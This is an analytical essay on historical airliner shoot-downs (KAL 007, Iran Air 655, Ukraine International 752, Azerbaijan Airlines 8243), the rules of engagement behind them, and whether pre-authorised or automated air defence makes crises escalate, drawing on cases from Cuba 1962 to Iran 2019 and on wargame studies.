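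KAL 007 was shot down at about half past ten at night Moscow time, and by most accounts Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, heard about it only afterwards. His government then claimed to have proof that the airliner was on an American spy mission. Officials hid the flight recorders until a memo about them reached Boris Yeltsin's staff in 1992, according to the South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story*. By then a Soviet newspaper had done its own investigation, which Oberg (1991) described to American readers in *The Truth About KAL-007*.

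The record of the Korean Air Lines shoot-down is still incomplete. According to ACIG, an air combat website that reproduces the transcripts, the ground controllers' transmissions to the fighters are available only from 18:20, six minutes before the missile hit. ICAO's governing council released the 1993 report without endorsing it, according to a British diplomatic telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993).

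### From USS Stark to the rules for the Gulf

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi warplane hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had tracked the aircraft and radioed it but did not fire at it.

American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The revision made clear that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews. A notice told civil pilots to monitor the distress frequencies and warned that aircraft which ignored calls or flew in a threatening way might be at risk.

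By July 1988 a captain had to identify an aircraft positively before engaging it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. If there was no time to ask a superior, he could declare it hostile himself. Under a separate directive, crews had to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This was less permissive than weapons free, but it likewise presumed that an aircraft was an enemy until shown otherwise. A standing order also included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

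The shift had started before the attack on the Stark. A supplement of September 1986 had warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that looked normal until the last moment. The intelligence may have been sound, but if an attacker can look normal, normal behaviour no longer counts in an aircraft's favour, and answering the radio becomes almost the only way for its pilot to show that he is not a threat.

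Recent experience pushed crews the same way. In the month to 2 July 1988, American ships issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But crews challenged aircraft they already found suspicious, so these figures don't reflect the overall mix of traffic. At Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that airliners shared with the air force, F-14 fighters had been making about one flight a day. The timetable for 3 July listed ten airline flights, at six different departure times. So a crew that saw an aircraft take off from there should have initially considered it several times more likely to be an airliner than an F-14.

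### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, under Captain Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar, computers and missiles. Department of Defense investigators reconstructed the sequence below from the ship's data tapes and testimony. Times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

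- 06:43: The Vincennes opens fire on the boats.
- 06:47: Flight 655 takes off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detects it 47 miles away.
- 06:49: The crew begin to warn it by radio.
- 06:50: An operator reports an IFF code that the crew associate with Iranian F-14s, and "F-14" spreads over the internal voice circuits.
- 06:51: With the aircraft 28 miles away, the Vincennes tells the task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. He agrees but wants a warning first. In the same minute an officer jumps up and tells Rogers that it may be an airliner. Rogers raises a hand to show that he has heard.
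- 06:52: The aircraft passes 20 miles. Rogers holds fire because nobody has detected the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter.
- 06:53: The frigate USS Sides gives a last warning at between 15 and 16 miles, and Rogers decides to fire.
- 06:54:05: He turns the firing key. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 06:54:43, killing all 290 people on board.

Rogers had known of the aircraft for about four minutes. The task force commander could not independently check the report of an F-14 in the time available. Airline timetables were in his operations office but not in the room where he followed the fighting. It was nearly three in the morning in Washington, and President Ronald Reagan heard about the engagement afterwards.

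Aegis had the right data throughout. The table compares what it recorded with what the crew reported at the time or recalled later. (Civil and military aircraft both use Mode 3 of IFF, while Mode 2 is military.)

| | Aegis recorded | Crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode 3 only | A Mode 2 code linked to F-14s |
| Height at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Height just before launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
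| Speed just before launch | 380 knots | 445 knots |

The false IFF code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had aimed his interrogator at the area of the airport, and its range setting did not follow the airliner as it moved away. Radio signals also travelled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions.

The reported descent is harder to explain. One petty officer repeatedly said on the voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, and he was shouting by the end, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is already sure of a story rejects facts that don't fit it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a less psychological explanation. When the Vincennes and the Sides linked their tracks, the computer gave Flight 655 a new number, and its old number,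 4474, went to an American jet far away. Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

The 1988 chronology partly supports this. It records an operator on the Vincennes selecting track 4474 for five seconds at about 06:52, when that track showed 448 knots. But 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds later, and according to the published times, the petty officer was still reporting a descent after that. The mix-up may explain how the error started but not why it continued. Some of the testimony may also be false memory, since Aegis did not show a height of 7,800 feet until after the missiles had hit.

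On the Vincennes, the large screens in front of Rogers could not show changes in altitude. His senior air defence adviser had this information on a small display at his own console but relayed the petty officer's reports without checking it. Another officer, new to his post, kept getting the firing sequence wrong, and a colleague pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times before it worked. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed one another instead, unlike the Patriot crews in 2003 who believed computers that had misclassified friendly aircraft.

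Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that any one error had decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe meant to defend Rogers, but his argument is also a serious criticism of the rules. If he was right, a crew that read every instrument correctly might still have shot down the airliner.

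Crowe listed the problems that Rogers could not discount, and several of them were weak evidence of an attack:

- The aircraft came from a military airfield, but airliners used it too.
- It was flying straight at the ship, but the Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so anything on that route would have done the same.
- It did not answer. Five of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and the Navy's own briefing had told crews that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would reply there. The civil warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.
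- It gave off no recognisable radar emissions, which suggests an airliner at least as much as a fighter.

The officers of the Sides interpreted much of the same evidence differently from those of the Vincennes. Their captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because F-14s had little capability against ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner and reporting this, but the officer they said they had told did not recall hearing it. The captain did not pass on his judgement because he assumed that the Vincennes's crew, with their better radar, knew more than he did.

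Defence officials at first said the aircraft was flying unusually fast for an airliner at low altitude, descending towards the Vincennes and transmitting an F-14's signals (Los Angeles Times, *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*). Reagan called the engagement a proper defensive action on the day it happened, relying on the same false reports as the captain had. About a week later a Pentagon spokesman acknowledged that the Sides and the Dubai control tower had reported no descent (Los Angeles Times, *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*). In August the Pentagon published its finding that the airliner had been climbing slowly in its corridor and that the crew had misinterpreted the data (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*), and Reagan concurred (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

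### Ukraine International 752

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting a counterstrike, its commanders put air defences around Tehran on the highest alert, but the airspace over the capital stayed open. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs the shoot-down that followed, partly from Iran's own reports.

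The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. According to Iran, its operator could not fire without approval from a coordination centre. Flight 752 received military clearance before starting its engines at 05:55 local time, and took off at 06:12. The operator detected it at 06:13:56 and apparently took it for a cruise missile. Iran's investigators say that he tried to report it to the coordination centre at 06:14:19, that the message never got through, and that he fired at 06:14:39. He fired again 30 seconds later. The aircraft crashed at 06:18:23, killing all 176 people on board.

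Someone had misaligned the launcher by about 105 degrees. (Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* gives the figure from Iran's first report, 107.) An airliner climbing away from the airport in the south-east therefore seemed to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. But the Canadian team's experts pointed out that a false bearing doesn't change a target's speed or make a climbing aircraft look level. The operator should have had other clues, though the team could not establish how precisely his display showed height. IFF may have been no help, because Russian military interrogators often use a different radio band from civil transponders.

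Iran's explanation focuses on the operator. According to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), Iran's factual report of July 2020 described a chain of errors, the fourth of which was the operator's launch without orders. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) also reports that the operator breached military procedure by firing without confirmation.

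The Canadian team found nothing to contradict this. It thought Iran had probably delegated authority to fire lower in the chain of command than usual that night, but that the delegation was very unlikely to have reached the level of an individual launcher. It also found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the shoot-down.

The team disputed that the operator's mistakes were a sufficient explanation. Nine flights had left the same airport that night, four of them after 04:54, when Iran says the crew moved the launcher 100 metres and introduced the error. If the operator had followed the required procedure for those four flights, his superiors should have noticed that he was reporting aircraft in the wrong place. Iran replies, in effect, that the launcher was on standby until 06:07. The team found this hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert. It also could not confirm that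 the operator ever tried to call.

Neither government is neutral. Iran had reasons to blame a junior soldier, and Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Canada's team also relied partly on classified material that outsiders cannot check. But the Canadian argument about the earlier flights doesn't depend on that material, because it follows from Iran's own times and procedures. Iran's final report excluded the military's role from its scope, so it contains no response to this argument beyond the claim about standby.

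The time pressure was severe. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by Iran's own timeline the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to call.

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Civil officials had an eyewitness account almost at once, because an Iranian airline pilot had told the airport's controllers about missiles. On the night of 10 January President Hassan Rouhani announced that the armed forces had found "human error". According to press reports later that month, the commanders had informed him only that day.

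### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijani Embraer jet was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while air defences there were engaging Ukrainian drones. Something outside the aircraft badly damaged it. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea to Aktau, Kazakhstan, where it crashed as they tried to land, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

President Vladimir Putin apologised three days later that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not admit that Russia had fired on the aircraft. Kazakh investigators reported in February 2025 that foreign metal objects had pierced it, but did not identify them. In October 2025 Putin told President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, and he mentioned technical faults in the air defence system. His account broadly explains the cause, but he did not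 say who had authorised the missiles or what the air defence crew had seen on their screens, so the case adds little to an argument about levels of command.

### Was the rule too permissive, broken, or followed on false information?

| Case | Prior rule | Time available | Communications | Level of decision | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 | Weapons allowed against intruders that units could not otherwise stop | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Working between generals | Regional air defence commanders | Assumed a spy plane and did not check |
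| Iran Air 655 | Fire first on hostile intent | About 4 minutes | Working; superior agreed | Ship's captain | Crew misreported correct data |
| Ukraine International 752 | No launch without approval | 43 seconds | Failed, according to Iran | Operator of one launcher | Mistook a departing airliner for an incoming missile, then fired without approval |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Missiles exploded near an airliner during a drone attack |

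These crews and commanders were presumably all wrong about the target, so "false information" fits every case but explains little by itself. It helps to ask what kind of act each shot would have been if the target had been what they believed it was.

If Flight 007 had been a reconnaissance plane, the Soviet commanders would have killed the crew of an aircraft that was attacking nobody and was leaving Soviet airspace. The rule that let them fire was therefore too permissive even for the plane they thought they were facing. Better identification would have saved the airliner, but so would a rule that reserved missiles for an imminent attack, even if nobody had identified the plane.

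If Flight 655 had been an F-14 diving at a ship in the middle of a battle, most people would think Rogers was right to fire. He followed the rule, but his information was false. The rules also influenced that information, because crews who must label a track "assumed enemy" from the start will look for confirmation. Crist seems to have recognised this, because in his endorsement of the investigation he ordered a correction to the directive that applied the label to all tracks from Iran.

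An operator who shot down a real cruise missile over Tehran without permission would still have broken the rule, but his commanders might have rewarded him. This is a weakness in rules that require consent, because an operator who believes a missile is seconds away and gets no answer has a strong reason to disobey and knows that success will probably excuse him. The rule therefore needed to cover lost communications. If Iran's account is complete, it did, since no approval meant no launch. The operator also had to be trained to accept that, but Iran has published almost nothing about his training. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that he may have been an instructor on the system.

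### Would a call to the political level have helped?

Only the Soviet commanders clearly had time to call a minister. A minister in Moscow would have known no more about the aircraft than Kornukov did. But he would have had less reason to fear a reprimand for letting it escape, and he might have considered how Japan and the United States would react, which was not an air base commander's job. He might still have told the generals to shoot it down, but the call would at least have led someone to consider Kamensky's question again.

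For Flight 655, four minutes was barely enough to reach somebody in Washington, and only if the line was open and a senior official was awake. Rogers did consult the task force commander, who agreed because the only description he had was of an F-14. Asking a president would hardly have helped, because he would have heard the same description. The operations office that held the airline timetables could have done more, as could the captain of the Sides if anyone had asked him.

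Nobody could have consulted a minister about Flight 752 in 43 seconds. But the military itself had the useful information, because it had cleared the flight to start its engines nearly twenty minutes earlier. If the operator's commanders had sent him a list of departures, he would have had a reason to expect an airliner at about ten past six.

The political level did matter that night, several hours before the launch. The Canadian team judged it very likely that the Supreme Council for National Security, which coordinates Iran's civil and military leaders, had the final word on whether to close the airspace. The airliner took off four hours after the attack on the bases. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights from the airport as "low" and the risk near the Iraqi border as high or very high. Closing the airport until the alert ended would have kept airliners off the operator's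 screen, and the decision required no information about any particular target.

American leaders also had months to consider whether warships should fight under a busy airway, and how a captain should treat an aircraft that did not answer. Ministers are badly placed to identify a radar track, but they can decide how many innocent aircraft will be within range of the launchers. Seniority does not guarantee a good decision here either, since Iran's senior decision-makers had plenty of time and still chose badly.

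### Refusals to fire

Correct decisions not to fire rarely leave a record, so these shoot-downs cannot show how often crews make the wrong decision, or whether ministers would do so less often. Finding out would require counting the doubtful tracks that crews let pass.

A few correct refusals to fire appear in the 1988 investigation because it followed a disaster. American ships issued 150 challenges in a month without shooting down an airliner. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot answered, turned as instructed and almost hit another airliner. The Halyburton did not fire, so this would count as a correct refusal.

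The Tehran operator's record is uncertain in the same way. If his launcher was operating all night, as the Canadian team thinks likely, he may have tracked several airliners leaving the airport without firing on any of them, and we would need to know what was different about Flight 752. If the launcher was on standby until 06:07, as Iran maintains, Flight 752 was the first departure from the airport that he had to judge after the launcher was moved.

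## Do engagements authorised in advance make crises escalate?

*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity of a conflict or in the area it covers. It takes at least two decisions, one side's to fire and the other's to respond. A government that loses an aircraft may shoot back whether or not the people who fired were following a rule set in advance. Prior authorisation speeds up the decision to fire, but its effect on the decision to respond is disputed.

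People commonly argue that engagements authorised in advance make escalation more likely, because speed leaves leaders no time to signal or stop and because two automated forces can set each other off. There are also common arguments that they make it less likely, because a published threshold deters when everyone knows what will happen and because governments can more easily forgive a shot by a junior officer.

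### Speed, and the time to stop

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, base their warning on the Cold War. Early-warning systems on both sides reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, for reasons that included sunlight reflected off clouds and training tapes loaded by accident. In every case people checked again and held back. They had time because bombers would have taken hours to arrive and ballistic missiles 10 to 30 minutes. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow also had a hotline.

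Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, expect armed forces that compete on speed to give up this margin. They quote Bob Work, then deputy head of the Pentagon, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that a rival more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider. Altmann and Sauer belong to a committee that campaigns for arms control of robots, and they want a treaty banning weapons that take life-and-death decisions away from humans.

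Some scholars argue that automation can also give leaders more time to consider a response. They expect better early-warning systems to detect an attack sooner and more accurately, according to a review of the debate in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

Another reply is that shooting quickly does not require deciding quickly whether to retaliate. If a battery destroys a missile in twenty seconds, the minister who has to decide about retaliation can still take all night. She may also find it easier to do nothing, because a successful interception leaves no deaths to avenge, as a failed one might. The danger that Altmann and Sauer describe is much greater if somebody has also authorised the retaliation in advance, for example through a rule to shoot down missiles approaching the port and then destroy the launcher, because political leaders are then no longer free to stop at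 the interception.

### When two automated forces meet

Altmann and Sauer's worst case involves two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a political crisis. Each side's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, and a drone that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other fires back. Nobody could have tested how the two swarms would interact, because neither side would let the other examine its software.

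Their evidence that such runaway reactions occur comes from commerce. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon drove an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million within weeks. Two pricing rules that are ordinary on their own can have this effect. Suppose one program always charges 0.998 times its rival's price and the other always charges 1.27 times. Each round multiplies the price by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.267, so a $100 book costs more than $22 million after 52 rounds.

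The same arithmetic gives a crude model of a military exchange. If one side answers each blow with *a* times its force, and the other with *b* times, the exchange grows when

a × b > 1

and fades when the product is below 1. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.5, each round is a quarter weaker than the last, and after ten rounds the blows have shrunk to about 6% of the original. So one restrained side can stop the spiral even if the other overreacts every time. Real armed forces don't answer in fixed proportions, of course, and a new false alarm can start the whole thing again.

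Stock exchanges have a further safeguard in circuit breakers, which suspended trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 and prevented a worse one. High-speed trading programs had played an essential part in that crash. Altmann and Sauer point out that a market has an authority that can impose such a pause on everyone, while states have none. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, calls the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war". He has also argued that, when swarms fight, the side with the best algorithms for coordinating and reacting quickly may win, which would put a side that paused voluntarily at a disadvantage. But Schwartz and Horowitz also cite him, among other scholars, on the possible stabilising effects of automation.

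Air defence fits this model badly. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile over the defender's port does no damage to the other side's remaining forces, so the other side's software has little to respond to. Altmann and Sauer treat such defences only as forerunners of the weapons that worry them, because the defences sit in one place or on a ship, fire at objects and follow tight parameters. They also say their mechanism would not operate against an enemy without autonomous weapons. The escalation risk from an air defence battery comes mostly from hitting something by mistake, such as a crewed aircraft, or from a system that automatically fires back at the source of an attack.

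### A rule that the other side knows

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of modern deterrence theory, asked how anyone could believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, and the other may give way because an accident is now more likely. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. A leader can also make a threat credible by removing her own ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

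Prior authorisation can deter in either of these ways. A published engagement threshold resembles the discarded steering wheel, because the other side knows exactly what will bring a shot. Delegating to nervous local commanders is closer to the edge of the cliff, because the other side cannot be sure what will make them fire.

The Soviet nuclear system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, combined automation with delegation to a person. Once operators switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost communication with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Like the American instructions to the Atlantic commander in the 1950s, it treated lost communications as evidence of an attack.

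Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They surveyed British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, and randomly varied how Russia threatened NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. All three surveys produced some evidence that an automated threat worked better than one that humans would carry out, but the effect was inconsistent across measures.

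Automation also had drawbacks for the side making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. The public also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than threats left to humans, though the MPs did not.

I expect these findings to carry over only weakly to air defence. Automation makes a nuclear threat more believable because a sane leader might otherwise refuse to carry it out. A leader risks far less by shooting down an aircraft over their own territory, so that threat is already fairly believable, and the other side may instead doubt that the rule applies to its aircraft.

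### An officer to blame

If a battery commander fires without asking, his government can say that it never wanted the shot. The other government can accept this, or pretend to, and avoid a fight without looking weak. In related work, the political scientist Austin Carson found that governments keep conflicts limited by keeping clashes out of public view. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) applies Carson's argument to drones, whose loss a government can disavow more easily because no pilot is killed or captured.

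One objection is that a government that blames its own officer also admits that it does not fully control its weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the fear of rogue officers as a reason delegation can make nuclear threats more frightening. An opponent who believes the government's apology may still destroy the battery in case the same officer fires again, and will be harder to convince after a second incident.

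This claim also conflicts with the one about published thresholds. A government that has said for years that it will shoot down any intruder can't easily call a shootdown a mistake, so it has to choose between giving a clear warning beforehand and being able to use that excuse afterwards.

### A spy plane over Cuba, 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile destroyed an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, had ordered the shot after failing to reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev. Moscow had not authorised it. The forces in Cuba had permission to defend themselves against an American attack, and the generals stretched this to cover a single unarmed aircraft photographing their positions.

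President John F. Kennedy and his advisers did not know any of this. Most of them thought the shot was a deliberate Soviet escalation and struggled to reconcile it with the more conciliatory message that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent the evening before. The Soviets could truthfully have blamed a disobedient junior commander, but this excuse did little to restrain the Americans because nobody had offered it to them.

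The Americans also had a threshold. Four days earlier, Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if a U-2 was shot down, aircraft should destroy the surface-to-air missile (SAM) site responsible. Kennedy had kept the final decision for himself, or for his Secretary of Defense if nobody could reach him. When a U-2 was shot down, he did not order the strike. According to minutes of that day's meeting, quoted by Lin-Greenberg, he said that if the Soviets fired on more planes, "we should take out the SAM sites in Cuba by air action". His brother Robert reportedly made a veiled threat of such strikes to the Soviet ambassador, and Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his nuclear missiles. The Soviet defence minister told the commanders in Cuba that they had been too hasty.

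This is probably the best evidence for Altmann and Sauer's view of humans as circuit breakers. If Kennedy had delegated the retaliation to an air force general, or to a machine, American bombs would likely have killed Soviet soldiers that afternoon while the two governments were close to a settlement. But the example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that the decision to retaliate needed a human at the top. The Soviets already had a rule requiring Moscow's consent, and two generals who could not reach their superior had fired anyway.

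### A Russian bomber on the Turkish border, 2015

Turkey announced its threshold for using force more than three years before it shot down a Russian aircraft. After Syria destroyed a Turkish reconnaissance jet in June 2012, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, said Turkey would treat any military element approaching from Syria in a threatening way as a target. Russia began its air campaign in Syria in September 2015. In early October, Turkey complained about Russian aircraft crossing the border and warned that the rules applied to them as well.

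On 24 November a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Turkey told the UN Security Council that it had warned the aircraft ten times in five minutes and that the bomber had then spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Russia denied that it had crossed the border, and the surviving crewman said he had heard no warning. Rebels killed the pilot as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue operation.

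Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu immediately said in public that he had given the order himself. Seventeen seconds was too short to telephone him about a particular aircraft, although the five minutes of warnings might have been long enough. More likely, he was taking responsibility for a standing order, authorised in advance at the political level, that the air force had applied.

The rule did not deter the flight, and it made the shot look deliberate. President Vladimir Putin called it a stab in the back, and his foreign minister said it looked like a planned provocation. Russia restricted trade and tourism, moved long-range S-400 air defence missiles to its base in Syria and broke off military contacts. According to Lin-Greenberg, Russia also launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

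Yet Russia did not attack Turkey, and the Russian foreign minister said within a day or so that his country did not intend to go to war. Little is publicly known about which strikes, if any, Russia's leaders considered and rejected. Turkey belongs to NATO, so an attack on its territory could have brought in the United States, and Russia had less risky ways to hurt Turkey. These reasons would have applied regardless of who authorised the shot.

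Turkey's excuse for shooting down the Russian jet came months later. In June 2016 President Erdoğan wrote to Putin to express regret. After the failed coup that July, Turkish officials announced that the pilots were in custody on suspicion of links to the plotters. This shifted blame for an act the prime minister had claimed as his own onto disloyal junior officers. By then both governments wanted to repair relations, so the story seems to have helped them reconcile rather than prevented an escalation.

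One month before it shot down the bomber, Turkey had shot down a Russian drone that strayed into its airspace. Lin-Greenberg reports that Russia publicly ignored the loss and did not visibly retaliate. Both incidents involved the same rule, border and governments. The bomber had a crew, though Russia may also have reacted more strongly because the bomber was its second loss in a few weeks and a far more public one.

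### An American drone near Iran, 2019

Early on 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4, a high-flying reconnaissance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it had stayed over international waters. The Guards immediately claimed responsibility and called the shootdown a clear message. It is less certain who gave the order, under what rule, and whether any politician approved it beforehand. Brigadier General Hajizadeh, the Guards' aerospace commander, who later had to explain the downing of Flight 752, said that an American patrol aircraft with about 35 people on board had been flying nearby and that his forces had chosen not to fire at it.

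President Donald Trump publicly suggested that an Iranian general or somebody else had made a mistake. The United States, which had lost the aircraft, was therefore offering Iran an excuse, and Iran rejected any need for one. In the usual account, the government at fault blames a subordinate and hopes that its opponent will accept the explanation. Trump may have believed that it was a mistake, or he may have wanted a reason to do less in response.

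American forces prepared to strike several Iranian sites that night. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off the attack ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump also said it made "a big, big difference" that nobody had been in the drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise credits the aircraft's lack of a crew with preventing a broader war.

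In all three cases, the people deciding whether to retaliate had hours or longer. None of them faced a machine that could respond within a second, so these shoot-downs can't refute the fear of a flash war. They do suggest that a quick or poorly authorised shot need not lead to a quick reply. But they are a biased sample, because they are famous partly for having nearly led to war, and a shoot-down that does start a war tends to be remembered as part of that war.

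### Seven teams and one missing aircraft

Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment to test whether people respond differently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five and gave each team half an hour to plan a response for a senior American commander. In the scenario, a fictional state had used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four randomly chosen teams were told that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three were told that it was crewed and that all four crew members had died.

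None of the drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. An Air Force cyber officer on one of these teams argued for moving forces into position first and using them only if the other side did not change its behaviour, but his teammates overruled him.

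If the three recommendations to strike had been spread at random among the seven teams, the chance of their matching the three teams whose crews had died would have been 1 in 35, or about 3%. This is suggestive, but Lin-Greenberg rightly says that seven games are too few for proper statistical inference. So he also surveyed 158 American officers, using a similar story and a fixed list of responses that ranged from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average they chose stronger responses for a crewed aircraft than for an uncrewed one, even if the pilot had been captured or rescued, which suggests that a death was not the only thing that mattered to them.

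The games did not vary who had authorised the shot, but a battery's commanders can still use them to help estimate C_wrong. Mistakenly shooting down a drone seems to cause much less escalation than mistakenly shooting down a crewed aircraft, which is another reason to set separate thresholds for the two. Repeated losses might change that, and Lin-Greenberg expects countries with few drones to lose patience sooner.

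Mistakes also become more common when their consequences are small. In another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that people may be readier to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. In a later talk, summarised in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he argued that leaders also send drones into confrontations where they would not risk a crew. Clashes could then become more frequent but less intense. A defence that fires freely at drones might therefore be fairly safe on any one day but still give two governments many more incidents to manage over a year.

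Real leaders have been more cautious than the three teams whose crews were killed. Kennedy did not strike after Anderson's death. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack. Lin-Greenberg's players acted as military planners, and he acknowledges that elected officials may have different preferences. The players' first recommendation is evidence about the advice a president receives, which the president may well reject.

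### RAND's game in the East China Sea

RAND, an American research organisation, came closer to testing automation itself in a wargame reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of autonomous systems. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

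The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published an account of the moves in December 2020:

1. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision system. It had little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to be fully autonomous. China watched.
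3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent aircraft and ships to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of the unmanned aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew, causing the first deaths.
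7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties.

The second move in the game most resembles the air defences in earlier sections, and it did not lead to escalation. The escalation came from a machine's odd decision, which the other side could not interpret, and from the belief that attacking unmanned targets was a small step. The first deaths came after Japan and the United States decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. RAND's conclusion about speed may well rest on details of play that the list of moves leaves out, but judging by the list alone, misreading contributed more to the escalation than speed did.

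RAND also compared the two sides. Japan and the United States mostly let people make decisions and put machines in harm's way, and RAND judged this combination less escalatory. China did the reverse, so it made decisions quickly and its losses included people. The comparison makes sense, but one game cannot separate the effect of fast decisions from the effect of sailors' deaths when the sides differed in both respects. The cautious side also lost the initiative and its fleets had to retreat, which would matter to a government choosing its rules.

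In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial and varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on strategy, and that players generally tried to combine diplomatic, economic and military tools whatever AI the rival had. However, the trial concerned a state's overall use of AI, not whether a machine had fired a particular shot.

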